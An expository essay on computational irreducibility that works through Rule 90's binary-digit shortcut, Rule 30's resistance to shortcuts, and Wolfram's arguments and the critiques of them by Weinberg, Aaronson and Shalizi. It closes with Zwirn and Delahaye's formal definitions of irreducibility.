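# Computational irreducibility and whether intelligence can shortcut the simulation of complex systems

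## Simulating a system and finding a shortcut

A process that follows definite rules is computationally irreducible if nobody, however clever, can learn its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named the idea in the 1980s and later argued that most complex systems are irreducible. If he is right, our ability to predict these systems is limited even when we know their rules and starting state perfectly.

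Much of traditional science deals with processes whose later states can be predicted without working through all the earlier ones. An idealised planet passes through every point of its orbit, but an astronomer can use a formula to calculate its position a thousand years from now directly. Wolfram uses this example in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the book that sets out his programme, to show what theorists usually hope for. *Simulation* means computing a system's state at step n by computing every earlier state in order. A *shortcut* is a method that gives the state at step n with much less work than simulation. A process with a shortcut is computationally reducible, and a process without one is computationally irreducible. "Much less" is loose and could be defined exactly in more than one way.

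### Cellular automata and their rule numbers

The standard examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states at once at each time step, using one fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In a 1983 survey for the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, Wolfram presented them as simple idealisations of natural systems and hoped that they would provide models for phenomena as different as fluid turbulence and patterns of biological growth. In the smallest family, the *elementary* cellular automata, the grid is a single row and each cell is either black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and the colours of its two immediate neighbours.

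Three cells in a row have eight possible colourings, and a rule sets the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. To number a rule, Wolfram writes the eight colourings in order from 111 down to 000, puts the middle cell's new colour under each, and reads the resulting eight digits as a binary number.

| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
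|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle cell, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New middle cell, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The string 01011010 is 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 = 90, and 00011110 is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30. Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, whatever its own colour was. Rule 30 gives a cell its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite colour otherwise.

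Both rules are easy to run by hand from one black cell on an endless white row. At the first step of Rule 30, the black cell has the neighbourhood 010, the cell to its left has 001 and the cell to its right has 100. The rule's table gives 1 for all three, so the new row is 111. At the second step, the relevant neighbourhoods from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give the row 11001. Under Rule 90, the first step gives 101. The neighbourhoods at the second step are then 001, 010, 101, 010 and 100, which give 10001.

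| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Over more steps, Rule 90 produces triangles nested inside larger triangles, and a magnified portion looks like the whole. Rule 30 produces some regularity on the left side of its pattern, but much of the rest looks random, including the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

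### The shortcut for Rule 90

Under Rule 90, a black cell contributes a 1 to the cell on its left and a 1 to the cell on its right in the next row, and two contributions to the same cell cancel. After n steps, each contribution descending from the single starting cell has made n moves, each one cell left or right. Those that have made k moves right and n−k moves left reach the same cell regardless of order, and there are C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) possible orders. Since contributions cancel in pairs, that cell is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(n,k) is odd. The cells between these positions receive no contributions, so they are white. The binomial coefficients are the entries of Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, so the Rule 90 pattern is Pascal's triangle reduced modulo 2, as Wolfram describes it in *Pascal's triangle and rule 90*.

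This formula is not very useful as it stands, because for n = 1,000,000 the largest coefficient has about 300,000 decimal digits. But the colour depends only on whether the coefficient is odd, which we can determine without computing it. The coefficient is even if k, written in binary, has a 1 in any position where n has a 0 in the same position, and odd otherwise. This rule is a special case of a theorem by the French mathematician Édouard Lucas.

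The saving comes from a property of arithmetic modulo 2. Wolfram's 1983 survey represents a row of cells as a polynomial, in which the coefficient of xⁱ is the colour of the cell at position i. One step of Rule 90 then multiplies the polynomial by (x + x⁻¹), with all arithmetic modulo 2. Two steps multiply it by (x + x⁻¹)² = x² + 2 + x⁻², which reduces to x² + x⁻² modulo 2. Squaring again gives x⁴ + x⁻⁴ for four steps, and so on, so 2ʲ steps amount to one jump of 2ʲ places in each direction.

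Every whole number n is a sum of distinct powers of two, one for each 1 in its binary form, so n steps can be replaced by one jump for each of those powers. Each jump goes left or right, and k is the sum of the powers whose jumps go right. Different choices lead to different cells, so nothing cancels any more. The black cells are therefore those whose k has 1s only in places where n also has them. This matches the rows worked by hand. Step 4 is 100 in binary, which allows only k = 0 and k = 4, the two ends of the row. Step 5 is 101, which allows k = 0, 1, 4 and 5.

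Now let n be 1,000,000, or 11110100001001000000 in binary. Take the cell that lies 65,600 moves right and 934,400 moves left of the start. Since 65,600 = 65,536 + 64, its binary form has two 1s, and n has a 1 in both of those places. The cell is black. For the next candidate, k = 65,601, there is an additional 1 in the last place, where n has a 0, and that cell is white. Each answer takes at most 20 comparisons of digits. Simulation would have to fill in every row down to the millionth, and because row t is 2t + 1 cells wide, that comes to roughly 10¹² cell updates. (Wolfram's survey reports about a quarter of a million updates for a picture of 500 steps, which is 500².)

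The shortcut also works for any other starting row. Under Rule 90, the pattern from a row with many black cells is the combination of the patterns each black cell would produce alone, with overlapping black cells cancelling in pairs. The binary form of 1,000,000 contains seven 1s, so a single black cell leads to 2⁷ = 128 black cells after a million steps. To find the colour of any cell at that step, one can therefore look up 128 cells in the starting row. The cell is black if an odd number of them are black, and white otherwise.

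Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 30. The argument from jumps fails because patterns under Rule 30 do not superpose. Two adjacent black cells, 11, become 1101 after one step, whereas superposing the patterns that each cell produces alone would give 1001. This does not rule out other methods. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered money for answers to three questions about the centre column, including how much work it takes to compute the nth cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) still leaves that question open.

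### How running time grows

Computer scientists compare methods by counting elementary operations, such as updating a cell or comparing two digits, and asking how the count grows with n. They ignore constant factors, because a faster computer changes those but not the growth. A method that takes "order n²" operations, written O(n²), needs at most a fixed multiple of n² operations once n is large. Doubling n quadruples the work for a method of order n² and doubles it for one of order n. For a method of order log n, doubling n adds only a fixed amount of work, because the base-2 logarithm of n is roughly the number of binary digits in n, and doubling a number adds one digit.

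| n | log n (base 2, rounded) | n | n² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| one thousand | 10 | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| one million | 20 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| one billion | 30 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

A machine that performs a billion updates a second would need about 17 minutes for 10¹² updates and more than thirty years for 10¹⁸. A person could do by hand the 30 comparisons of digits that replace those 10¹⁸ updates under Rule 90.

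Savings of this size also occur outside cellular automata. Raising a number to the millionth power by multiplying one factor at a time takes 999,999 multiplications. One can instead square repeatedly and use the binary digits of the exponent to decide when to put in an extra factor. This method, which Wolfram also illustrates in his book, takes 25 multiplications. It works for much the same reason as the shortcut for Rule 90. Doing the same operation twice amounts to a single operation of the same kind, so the number of steps covered can double each time.

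The saving also depends on how much of the output one wants. Computing a single cell of Rule 90 takes order log n operations, but the whole row at step n has 2n + 1 cells, so writing it down takes order n. A process might also have a modest shortcut but no dramatic one, since there is a lot of room between n² and log n. Wolfram's prize question is whether computing the nth centre cell of Rule 30 needs at least order n operations, but *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that even a method below n² would be of interest.

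### Turing machines, universality and halting

Counting operations requires specifying a machine that performs them. The usual choice is the Turing machine, an abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A fixed table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The machine runs until it reaches an instruction to halt, which may never happen.

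Although Turing machines are simple, some are *universal*, meaning that they can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can if given a suitable starting tape. Wolfram's 1983 survey points out that a universal computer needs only to be reprogrammed for each new calculation, not rebuilt. Cellular automata can also be universal, with the starting row serving as both program and data. To prove that an automaton is universal, mathematicians show that it can imitate a system already proved universal, for instance by finding moving patterns that serve as wires, logic gates and memory. They have done so for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that John Conway invented, and for the elementary Rule 110. Because universality concerns what a system does from suitably chosen starting states, it does not by itself imply that the run from a particular state, such as a single black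 cell, is hard to predict.

Universal machines raise one kind of question that no general method can answer. The *halting problem* is to find a method that always correctly determines whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved that no such method exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and determines whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would not. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

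Undecidability means that no single method works for every program, but particular cases may well be decidable. Wolfram's survey considers an automaton in which a cell becomes black if two or four of the five cells centred on it were black. He believed it was universal, which would mean that no general method can decide which starting rows eventually turn entirely white. Simulation still determined the outcome for every start whose black cells lie within a region of twenty cells, and the results for small starts suggested that about 93 per cent die out.

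The halting problem is also different from the search for shortcuts. Halting concerns the whole unlimited future of a run, whereas the state at step n can always be computed, by simulation if necessary, and the only question is how much computation it takes. In practice, a shortcut can be found for a machine without settling whether it halts. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built on the language model Gemini. The system found and formally proved rules for 11 small Turing machines, and these rules each cover many steps of the computation at once. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines ever halts.

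### Predictors

Predicting a system also requires computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept though nobody has proved it, no system can compute anything that a universal machine cannot. If it is true, a better predictor can use different methods or run faster than a worse one, but both have the same limits on what they can compute. Trained neural networks are now an important kind of predictor. Such a network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs closely match a set of examples and then leaves fixed. A single pass through the network takes the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given length, whether the input concerns step ten or step one million.

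Someone who knows the binary-digit shortcut for Rule 90 can get the answer with 20 comparisons, while someone who doesn't must do 10¹² updates. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30. Wolfram came to reject the idea that enough cleverness would overcome such obstacles, but that conclusion needs an argument, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. When can a predictor get the outcome with less computation than the run takes, and does it matter how clever the predictor is?

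## Wolfram's claim and his argument for it

Wolfram argues that intelligence cannot shortcut the simulation of most complex systems, because they are irreducible. He made the case in a four-page paper in *Physical Review Letters*, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), and again, at length and with more confidence, in chapter 12 of *A New Kind of Science* (2002). In 1985 he suggested that reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule". By 2002 he claimed that repetitive or nested behaviour is always reducible and that practically all other behaviour is irreducible.

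Wolfram makes three claims: that some systems are irreducible, that most systems with complex behaviour are, and that this limits theoretical science. Someone could accept the first claim and still think irreducible systems are rare, perhaps because they occur only where an engineer has built a computer. Someone could also accept the first two and doubt that irreducibility limits science much, because the questions scientists care about might have quick answers even when most questions about the same system do not.

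### The 1985 argument, premise by premise

The paper starts from the observation that physicists describe physical processes by computations, while computers are themselves physical systems. The core of the argument runs as follows:

1. A predictor can take a shortcut only if it performs more sophisticated computations than the system it predicts.
2. Every predictor is itself a physical computer.
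3. No physical system can perform more sophisticated computations than a universal computer.
4. Some physical systems are universal computers.
5. So no predictor has a general shortcut for those systems.

Every predictor is almost certainly a physical computer. Even a mathematician with a formula is one, since she needs a brain and probably paper to evaluate it.

The claim that no physical system can compute more than a universal computer is a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. Wolfram says it requires that space have finitely many dimensions and hold a finite density of information, and that information travel at a finite rate. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 2002, was not persuaded that nature meets these conditions. He argued that an automaton such as Rule 110 need not be equivalent to a brain or to the universe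 unless space, time and everything else come in discrete steps.

The 1985 paper lists electric circuits, gases of hard spheres with obstructions, and networks of chemical reactions as examples of physical systems that can act as universal computers. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single particle moving in a three-dimensional potential can be equivalent to a Turing machine.

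The premise about sophistication is the weakest, partly because the paper does not define the word. Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, an essay Wolfram published in January 2026, includes a Turing machine with only two internal states that is hard to reconcile with this premise. Given the worst input of 20 binary digits, the machine takes about four million steps to return the input unchanged, so a predictor could give the same answer immediately by returning the input. Wolfram could reply that whoever noticed this was more sophisticated than the machine, which in effect just counts in binary. But a universal computer can run the same program, so some of its runs certainly have shortcuts. The conclusion can therefore only be about a *general* shortcut, one that works for every starting state.

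Wolfram also describes how much work such a shortcut would save. To ask for the colour of one cell of an automaton after t steps, we have to give the rule, the starting row and the digits of t. For the simplest rules, the answer can be computed in the time it takes to read this input. For a universal automaton, Wolfram argues that computing the answer takes about t steps, which is exponentially more than the number of digits in t.

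The five-step argument concerns universal systems, and Wolfram conceded that the known ways of building computers out of gases or chemicals were "arcane". He wrote that if hard problems occurred only in such constructions, they would be rare. The paper's thesis is that they are common. As evidence, he printed seven patterns from simple automata and judged that the last four were "probably" irreducible. He also observed that scientists study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search, and that they know few shortcuts. He added that a system need not be universal to be irreducible, since a system that cannot perform every computation may still perform some that have no shortcut. That is true, and it matters for Rule 30, which nobody has proved universal. But the five-step argument gives no reason to think that any particular non-universal system is irreducible.

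### Outrunning a universal system

The book's second argument relies less on the word "sophisticated". Wolfram points out that a universal system can emulate any other system, including one used to predict its behavior. Any system that could systematically predict the universal system's behavior faster than that system produces it would therefore have to do the same for its own behavior.

Suppose that some predictor P always finds the state of a universal system U at step t in far fewer than t steps. We can program U to emulate P. This emulation is a run of U, so P can predict its result in even fewer steps. We can program U to emulate that prediction too, and so on. Each round answers the original question in fewer steps than the one before, until the answer takes fewer steps than reading the question. That is impossible, so P cannot exist.

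The argument leaves out the extra steps that emulation takes. If U needs ten steps to emulate each step of P, and P saves only a factor of five, then the emulation takes twice as long as the original run and there is no contradiction. So at best the argument excludes shortcuts that save more steps than emulation adds. The slowdown from emulation can be large. Weinberg noted in The New York Review of Books that the simpler the design of a universal computer, the more steps it needs to emulate each step of a practical one, which is why computer manufacturers do not sell Rule 110 machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also reviewed the book in 2002, pointed out that the known way of running a Turing machine inside Rule 110 was exponentially slow. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later reduced the slowdown to a polynomial one, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some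 fixed power of the original number.

Equal power to compute therefore does not imply equal speed, and the 1985 paper in effect grants this. It counts universal computers as comparable if their running times differ only by polynomials. The difference between n² and n is polynomial, so a comparison this coarse cannot exclude a method that cuts n² operations to n. (Complexity theory has exact theorems about speed, which come with conditions of their own.)

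Wolfram discusses one modest saving. For any automaton, we can write a new rule that performs several of the old steps at once. Two steps of an elementary rule depend on five cells, so the new rule's table has 2⁵ = 32 entries. Ten steps depend on 21 cells, so the table has more than two million. Wolfram says that such a rule is more complicated and may not reduce the total effort, and that true reducibility usually saves far more. That seems right, but he doesn't discuss savings between a constant factor and an exponential one.

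The argument also concerns the number of steps and doesn't directly limit how long they take. If a physical process takes one second per step and a computer can simulate a billion steps per second, the computer will get far ahead of the process even without a shortcut. The limit matters in practice when the process is fast or has too many parts for any computer to keep up.

### Typical starting states

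A proof that no predictor works for every starting state doesn't show how many starting states are hard to predict. Rule 110 is universal, for example, but some of its starting states are easy to predict. Under the rule, a white cell with two white neighbours stays white, so an entirely white row stays white forever.

The easy starting states can even be the overwhelming majority. For example, we can add a third colour, red, to Rule 110 and make a cell turn red if it or either of its neighbours is red. Rows without any red behave exactly as before, so the new automaton is still universal. If we colour each cell in the starting row at random, with all three colours equally likely, a cell can avoid being red at step 20 only if none of the 41 cells within reach started red. The probability of that is (2/3)⁴¹, or less than one in ten million, so a prediction of "red" will almost always be right.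 Wolfram would call this behaviour obviously simple, with some justification, but the example shows that universality alone does not make the typical run hard to predict.

Aaronson proved something similar about Rule 110, for the question of whether a given final row of n cells can come from a starting row of some permitted kind in exactly t steps. He thought it plausible that, for some choices of the permitted kind, this problem is among the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. But he found a fast method that answers it for all but a small fraction of final rows. There are exactly as many starting rows as possible final rows, and each starting row leads to one final row, so final rows have one starting row each on average, and few can have many. For the rest, we can trace the evolution backwards and check every candidate. This shows how a problem with very hard cases can be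 easy in most cases, but it is not a shortcut for predicting Rule 110, because the question is about the past.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram was aware of both gaps. His *Principle of Computational Equivalence* says that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations that are exactly equivalent in sophistication, and he adds that such systems do so even from typical simple starting states. This contradicts two expectations that he says in the book one might have had: that universality is rare, and that even a universal system needs very special starting states to do anything sophisticated.

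If the Principle is true, the argument no longer needs a separate proof of universality for each system. Rule 30 started from one black cell does not look simple, so the Principle implies that it is as sophisticated as anything that might try to predict it. Wolfram argued in 2017 that if Rule 30 is doing a computation as sophisticated as our brains or our mathematics, we cannot predict its behavior faster than it runs and must in effect trace each of its steps. This conclusion depends mostly on whether Rule 30 is that sophisticated. Even if it is, computational power is still different from speed, because two equally sophisticated systems may need very different numbers of steps for the same task.

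The best evidence for the Principle is that very simple systems have repeatedly turned out to be universal. While working for Wolfram, Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls in his review *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity* (written in 2002, published in 2005) that Wolfram had once declared universality impossible for an elementary automaton. The Principle also led Wolfram to conjecture that a particular Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Alex Smith, a student from Birmingham, proved the conjecture in 2007 and won a $25,000 prize from Wolfram's company.

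Such proofs show that universality needs less machinery than most people expected, and to that extent they make the Principle more plausible. They are much weaker evidence about how these machines behave from ordinary starting states. Running a program on one of these tiny machines requires translating it into a suitable starting state, and Aaronson observed that this translation was extremely complicated for every tiny universal machine known in 2002.

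Weinberg's more basic complaint, in The New York Review of Books, was that nobody had proved the conjecture and that Wolfram had not even stated it in a form that could be proved. A proof would need a definition of complex behaviour that does not already mention universality, or the Principle would be a tautology. Weinberg tried one candidate, which counts a pattern as random if no description of it is shorter than the pattern itself. By that standard, the output of Rule 110 from a single black cell is not random, because those words describe it completely. He concluded that, in practice, Wolfram's test is whether a pattern looks complex. Shalizi described the test as visual interest plus success in standard tests for randomness, and remarked that what we find visually interesting depends as much on us as on the pattern.

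A rule's output can look random even when the rule has a shortcut. From a random starting row, Rule 90 produces rows that look just as random, with no visible repetition or nesting, yet its shortcut works from any starting row. Wolfram can answer that Rule 90 produces a visibly nested pattern when it starts from a single black cell. But some other rule may have a shortcut and show no such regularity from any starting row that people have tried. If "not obviously simple" just means that nobody has found a shortcut, then the Principle amounts to the claim that no shortcut exists where nobody has found one, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

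Shalizi also rejected the step from universality to equal complexity. He agreed that any universal computer can emulate any other, but argued that this does not show that Rule 110 is as complex as anything in the universe. Aaronson, a milder critic, said the Principle seemed to express the conventional wisdom of theoretical computer science, and he could not see why it should give more insight into hard problems than the field's standard techniques.

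In *Living a Paradigm Shift*, a 2012 post for the book's tenth anniversary, Wolfram replied to the reviewers as a group. He answered the charge that the book makes no testable predictions by saying that the abstract study of programs resembles pure mathematics and should not be expected to make any. He said predictions come from applying its methods to nature, though he counted the 2007 Turing machine result as a successful abstract prediction. He said a few reviews had technical complaints, including some about definitions, but that as far as he knew no review had raised a relevant factual issue that the book had not already addressed. The post does not give the definition of complexity that Weinberg asked for.

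### The dispute over novelty

Much of the criticism was about credit. Shalizi wrote that in Wolfram's book "what is true is not new, and what is new is not true". He argued that the idea that simple rules can produce complex results had driven mathematical logic and computer science since Alan Turing, Emil Post and Andrei Kolmogorov, and was already widespread when Wolfram began to work on automata. Weinberg mentioned John von Neumann, Conway's Game of Life and the group that Edward Fredkin led at MIT. The physicist Leo Kadanoff, reviewing the book for *Physics Today*, also stressed that Fredkin had treated the universe as a digital computer. Wolfram's survey of a huge number of simple automata to find those with complex behaviour did seem new to Weinberg.

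The proof about Rule 110 caused the most bitterness. Shalizi called it the one impressive new result in the book, but objected that Cook had proved it. By his account, Wolfram treated the existence of the proof as a trade secret and took legal action after Cook presented it at a conference in 1998. Cook eventually published it under his own name in Wolfram's journal, *Complex Systems*. Shalizi disclosed his own stake in the dispute, which was that Wolfram's lawyers had threatened him and his co-authors over a paper that cited the proof.

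Wolfram answered complaints about missing references by pointing to the book's notes, which run to nearly 300,000 words and devote a significant part of that to history. He said that when people complained of an omission, he almost always found that the notes already discussed the work. He attributed much of the hostility to the discomfort of living through a paradigm shift.

Who had the idea first has no bearing on whether most complex systems are irreducible. Aaronson's remark about conventional wisdom suggests that computer scientists would readily grant that universal systems are common and that many problems have no known fast solution. But they have no proof of irreducibility for typical systems and typical starting states, and the Principle does not provide one.

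### Checking every small machine

Without a general proof, one can still try every possible shortcut up to a certain size, as Wolfram did in the book with Turing machines. The book presents one whose running time grows exponentially with the length of its input, and reports that no machine with up to four states does the same job faster. Wolfram conjectured that no machine of any size does it substantially faster. Aaronson doubted that such searches could go much further. The number of machines grows very quickly with the number of states, and finding out what a single machine does can run into the halting problem. In 2002 nobody knew the largest number of steps that a five-state, two-symbol machine can take on a blank tape before halting. An online collaboration established in 2024 that it is 47,176,870.

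Wolfram returned to the method in his January 2026 essay, running all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols. Of these, 2,017 stop on every input, and together they compute 189 different functions. For eight of the functions, every two-state machine that computes them needs at least about 2n² steps on the worst n-digit input. Such lower bounds are rare in the subject, but this one applies only to machines of that size. A machine with three states might be faster, and a large enough machine could store the answers to any fixed list of questions. The Wolfram Institute essay accordingly describes proofs of "restricted forms of computational irreducibility".

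The same search also turned up many cases of reducibility. Every two-state machine that halts on all inputs and whose running time grows exponentially computes something trivial, such as returning its input unchanged or nearly unchanged. The longest computations at this size are therefore the easiest to skip. Larger machines may well be different, but a long and busy run does not prove irreducibility. Wolfram maintains his general claim in the essay and describes irreducibility as increasingly central.

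### Limits on science, and pockets of reducibility

Wolfram believes that computational irreducibility is the fundamental reason why traditional theory has never got far with systems whose behaviour is not ultimately simple. He argues that mathematical formulas are useful only where behaviour is reducible, and he suspects that theorists have hidden this problem by defining their subjects to exclude everything else. If most complex systems are irreducible, scientists would have to study them by running explicit simulations.

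Weinberg accepted that physicists choose simple phenomena but thought they had a good reason: they want to discover laws, and in a simple case they can calculate what a theory predicts and compare it with experiment. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that Newton would never have found his laws by studying turbulence or snowflakes. Weinberg also found no real complex phenomenon that Wolfram's experiments had convincingly explained. Some of Wolfram's automata produce shapes like snowflakes after adding a few hundred molecules, but a real snowflake contains more than a thousand billion billion molecules.

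Wolfram's 1985 paper ends by allowing that, even for irreducible systems, people may still find questions that simpler computations can answer. The book's online edition at Wolfram Science gives an example from Rule 110, where one can skip ahead a limited number of steps in places that contain only a few well-separated structures. He later called such exceptions "pockets of reducibility" and claimed that every irreducible system contains them.

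We can work out the colour of some cells in Rule 30 by hand, without running every step. The pattern starts from a single black cell, and its left edge moves one place to the left at every step. If we count cells from that edge, the second cell is always black and the third is always white from step 2 onwards. The colour of the fourth cell depends on the second, third and fourth cells of the row before. Because the second is black and the third is white, Rule 30 changes the colour of the fourth cell at every step. It is black at step 3, so it is black at every later odd step and white at every even one, including step 1,000,000. Nobody knows a comparable method for the cell at the centre of the same row.

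The strength of the claim about pockets depends on which questions count. If any question counts, the claim is nearly trivial. For example, in every cellular automaton that starts from a single black cell on a stable white background, we know without running it that a cell too far away to have been influenced is still white. A much stronger claim would be that there are pockets around the questions people want answered, and neither irreducibility nor the Principle implies that. In Weinberg's account, particle physics has been lucky in this respect. Particles colliding at moderate energies produce complex showers whose details nobody can predict, but hardly anyone needs to. At higher energies, the energy goes into well-defined jets, which theorists can calculate and compare with experiment.

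## Exact definitions and what has been proved

Proving that a system is irreducible requires an exact definition, because the proof must rule out every method of predicting the system, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The natural definition, that the only way to learn the state at step n is to run all n steps, fails if taken literally.

### Why "no way but to run it" is hard to define

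For any particular step, there is a program that just prints the state at that step. The centre cell of Rule 30 at step 10¹⁰⁰ is either black or white, so either "print 1" or "print 0" gives the right answer immediately, although nobody knows which. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore consider a single program that must work for every step n.

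Counting steps isn't enough either, because we can speed up any slow machine by a constant factor. If a Turing machine with several tapes takes T(n) steps, another can do the same computation in T(n)/1000 + n steps by using a larger alphabet, in which one symbol stands for many old ones and one step replaces many. The type of machine matters too. To check whether a word of length n reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape needs order n² steps and a machine with two tapes only order n. Extra tapes never save more than this, since one tape can simulate many in the square of the time. A claim about the difference between n² and n therefore has to specify the machine.

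A program can also avoid producing a system's intermediate states without taking a shortcut. For example, it could store every row of a cellular automaton with black and white swapped, then swap the colors back in the last row. It never produces the automaton's own earlier rows, but it does the same work, so a useful definition has to count it as a simulation.

### Reaching a step sooner and reaching it by another path

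Whether a method can reach step n faster than simulation is a different question from whether it can get there without the earlier steps. The digits of π show the difference. In 1997, David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published the formula

π = Σₖ (1/16ᵏ) · [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula gives any digit of π in base 16 without the digits before it. To find digit n+1 after the point, we multiply the formula by 16ⁿ, which moves that digit to the first place after the point. Only the fractional part now matters, so in a term such as 4·16ⁿ⁻ᵏ/(8k+1) we can replace 16ⁿ⁻ᵏ by its remainder on division by 8k+1, which changes the term by a whole number. Repeated squaring gives the remainder in order log n multiplications of small numbers. About n terms need such a remainder, so the calculation takes order n log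 n operations. The best methods for computing *all* of the first n digits also take order n steps, times a few factors of log n, so the formula needs little memory but saves hardly any time.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that speed is irrelevant to free will. They imagine a computer that scans a cook's apartment, including his brain, and then works out inside a locked safe what he will make for breakfast. In their view, the freedom of his choice doesn't depend on whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast, but on whether it had to reproduce the thoughts that led him to the choice. They conjecture that universal computers usually have to do this, but they have not proved it.

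### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that covers both speed and path. They first considered one based on *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. An automaton would be irreducible if its nth row always had higher algorithmic complexity than the number n. This definition is too broad because it includes an automaton that just adds a black cell at each end of its row, which is easy to predict.

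Zwirn and Delahaye also considered *logical depth*, which Charles Bennett defined, roughly, as the time a string's shortest program takes to produce it. A string of coin flips has high algorithmic complexity but little depth, because its shortest program just prints it. A deep string has regularities that take a long computation to exploit. They rejected defining an automaton as irreducible if the depth of its nth row grows at least like n², because the shortest program may differ from row to row, whereas irreducibility concerns one program for all rows. Depth also fails for a process whose state is a single yes or no, because neither answer is complex or deep, yet finding the right one may take a very long time.

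Their own definition has four parts. Let E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on be the rows of an automaton from a fixed starting row.

1. A *simulator* is a Turing machine that, given any n, produces E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ in order.
2. An *efficient simulator* is one that no other simulator beats by more than a constant factor. Call its running time S(n).
3. An *approximation* of a simulator is a machine that produces data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, such that one fixed program P can recover each row Eᵢ from rᵢ cheaply. "Cheaply" means that P's running time becomes a vanishing fraction of S(i)/i, the average time that the efficient simulator spends on a row.
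4. The automaton is *irreducible* if every machine that computes Eₙ for all n is an approximation of a simulator.

The program that swaps black and white should count as an approximation, with the swapped rows as its data. The definition extends to any function f(n) on the whole numbers if we replace the rows with f(1), f(2) and so on.

They then prove that if an automaton is irreducible, no machine that computes every Eₙ can beat the efficient simulator by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any such machine M produces the data rᵢ on its way to Eₙ. We can interrupt M after each rᵢ, let P write out Eᵢ, and then let M continue. The combined machine is a simulator, so it needs at least a fixed fraction of S(n) steps. The interruptions together take much less than S(n) steps, so M itself must take the rest.

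The theorem shows that if computing an automaton's state requires following its path, it also requires the time that path takes, but it doesn't show that any automaton meets this condition. The paper sorts elementary automata by how long it takes to simulate them from one black cell and how long it takes to write down row n directly. Under Rule 158, for instance, odd rows have the form 1110011…0011 and even rows the form 11101110…11101, so we can write row n in order n steps, while simulation takes order n². For additive rules, whose patterns superpose as those of Rule 90 do, *Optimal Constrained Resource Allocation Strategies under Low Risk Circumstances* (2009) gives a method that evaluates a ring of n cells after m steps in order n log m operations instead of nm. Zwirn and Delahaye place Rules 30 and 110 in the class with no known direct method. Their table prints Rule 90 in place of Rule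 30, but this is a misprint, because the table also lists Rule 90 among the rules with a direct method and the text makes clear that Rule 30 belongs in the class without one.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) revised the 2011 definition after Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample. The program P now also receives n and i, and it may take up to a constant multiple of the average time per row. Row n of a growing automaton has about 2n cells, so writing it takes order n steps, which is also the average time an efficient simulator spends on a row. If P has to write each row out in full, the 2011 definition excludes Rule 30 and Rule 110 from the start.

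The revised version also distinguishes functions that require the whole path for every n from those that require it only for infinitely many n. Otherwise we could make any irreducible function reducible by inserting a 1 between its values. Zwirn noticed that a program can compute 3²ⁿ by squaring 3ⁿ, which skips the powers in between, and that it can multiply the factors of n! in any order. These observations weaken the case for two of the 2011 paper's candidates for irreducibility, 2ⁿ and n!.

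Even the revised definition may be too strict. A program can fill in an automaton's pattern along slanting lines instead of row by row. Each line consists of the cells with the same value of x + t, where x is a cell's position and t is its step. A cell depends on three cells in the row above, which lie on the same line or on the two lines before it. The program therefore only needs to store two earlier lines, and it produces row n one cell at a time, from left to right. It computes every cell, so it isn't a shortcut, but its memory never contains a complete earlier row. Unless there is a quick way to recover a row from these lines, Rule 30 fails the definition even if no method is faster than simulation.

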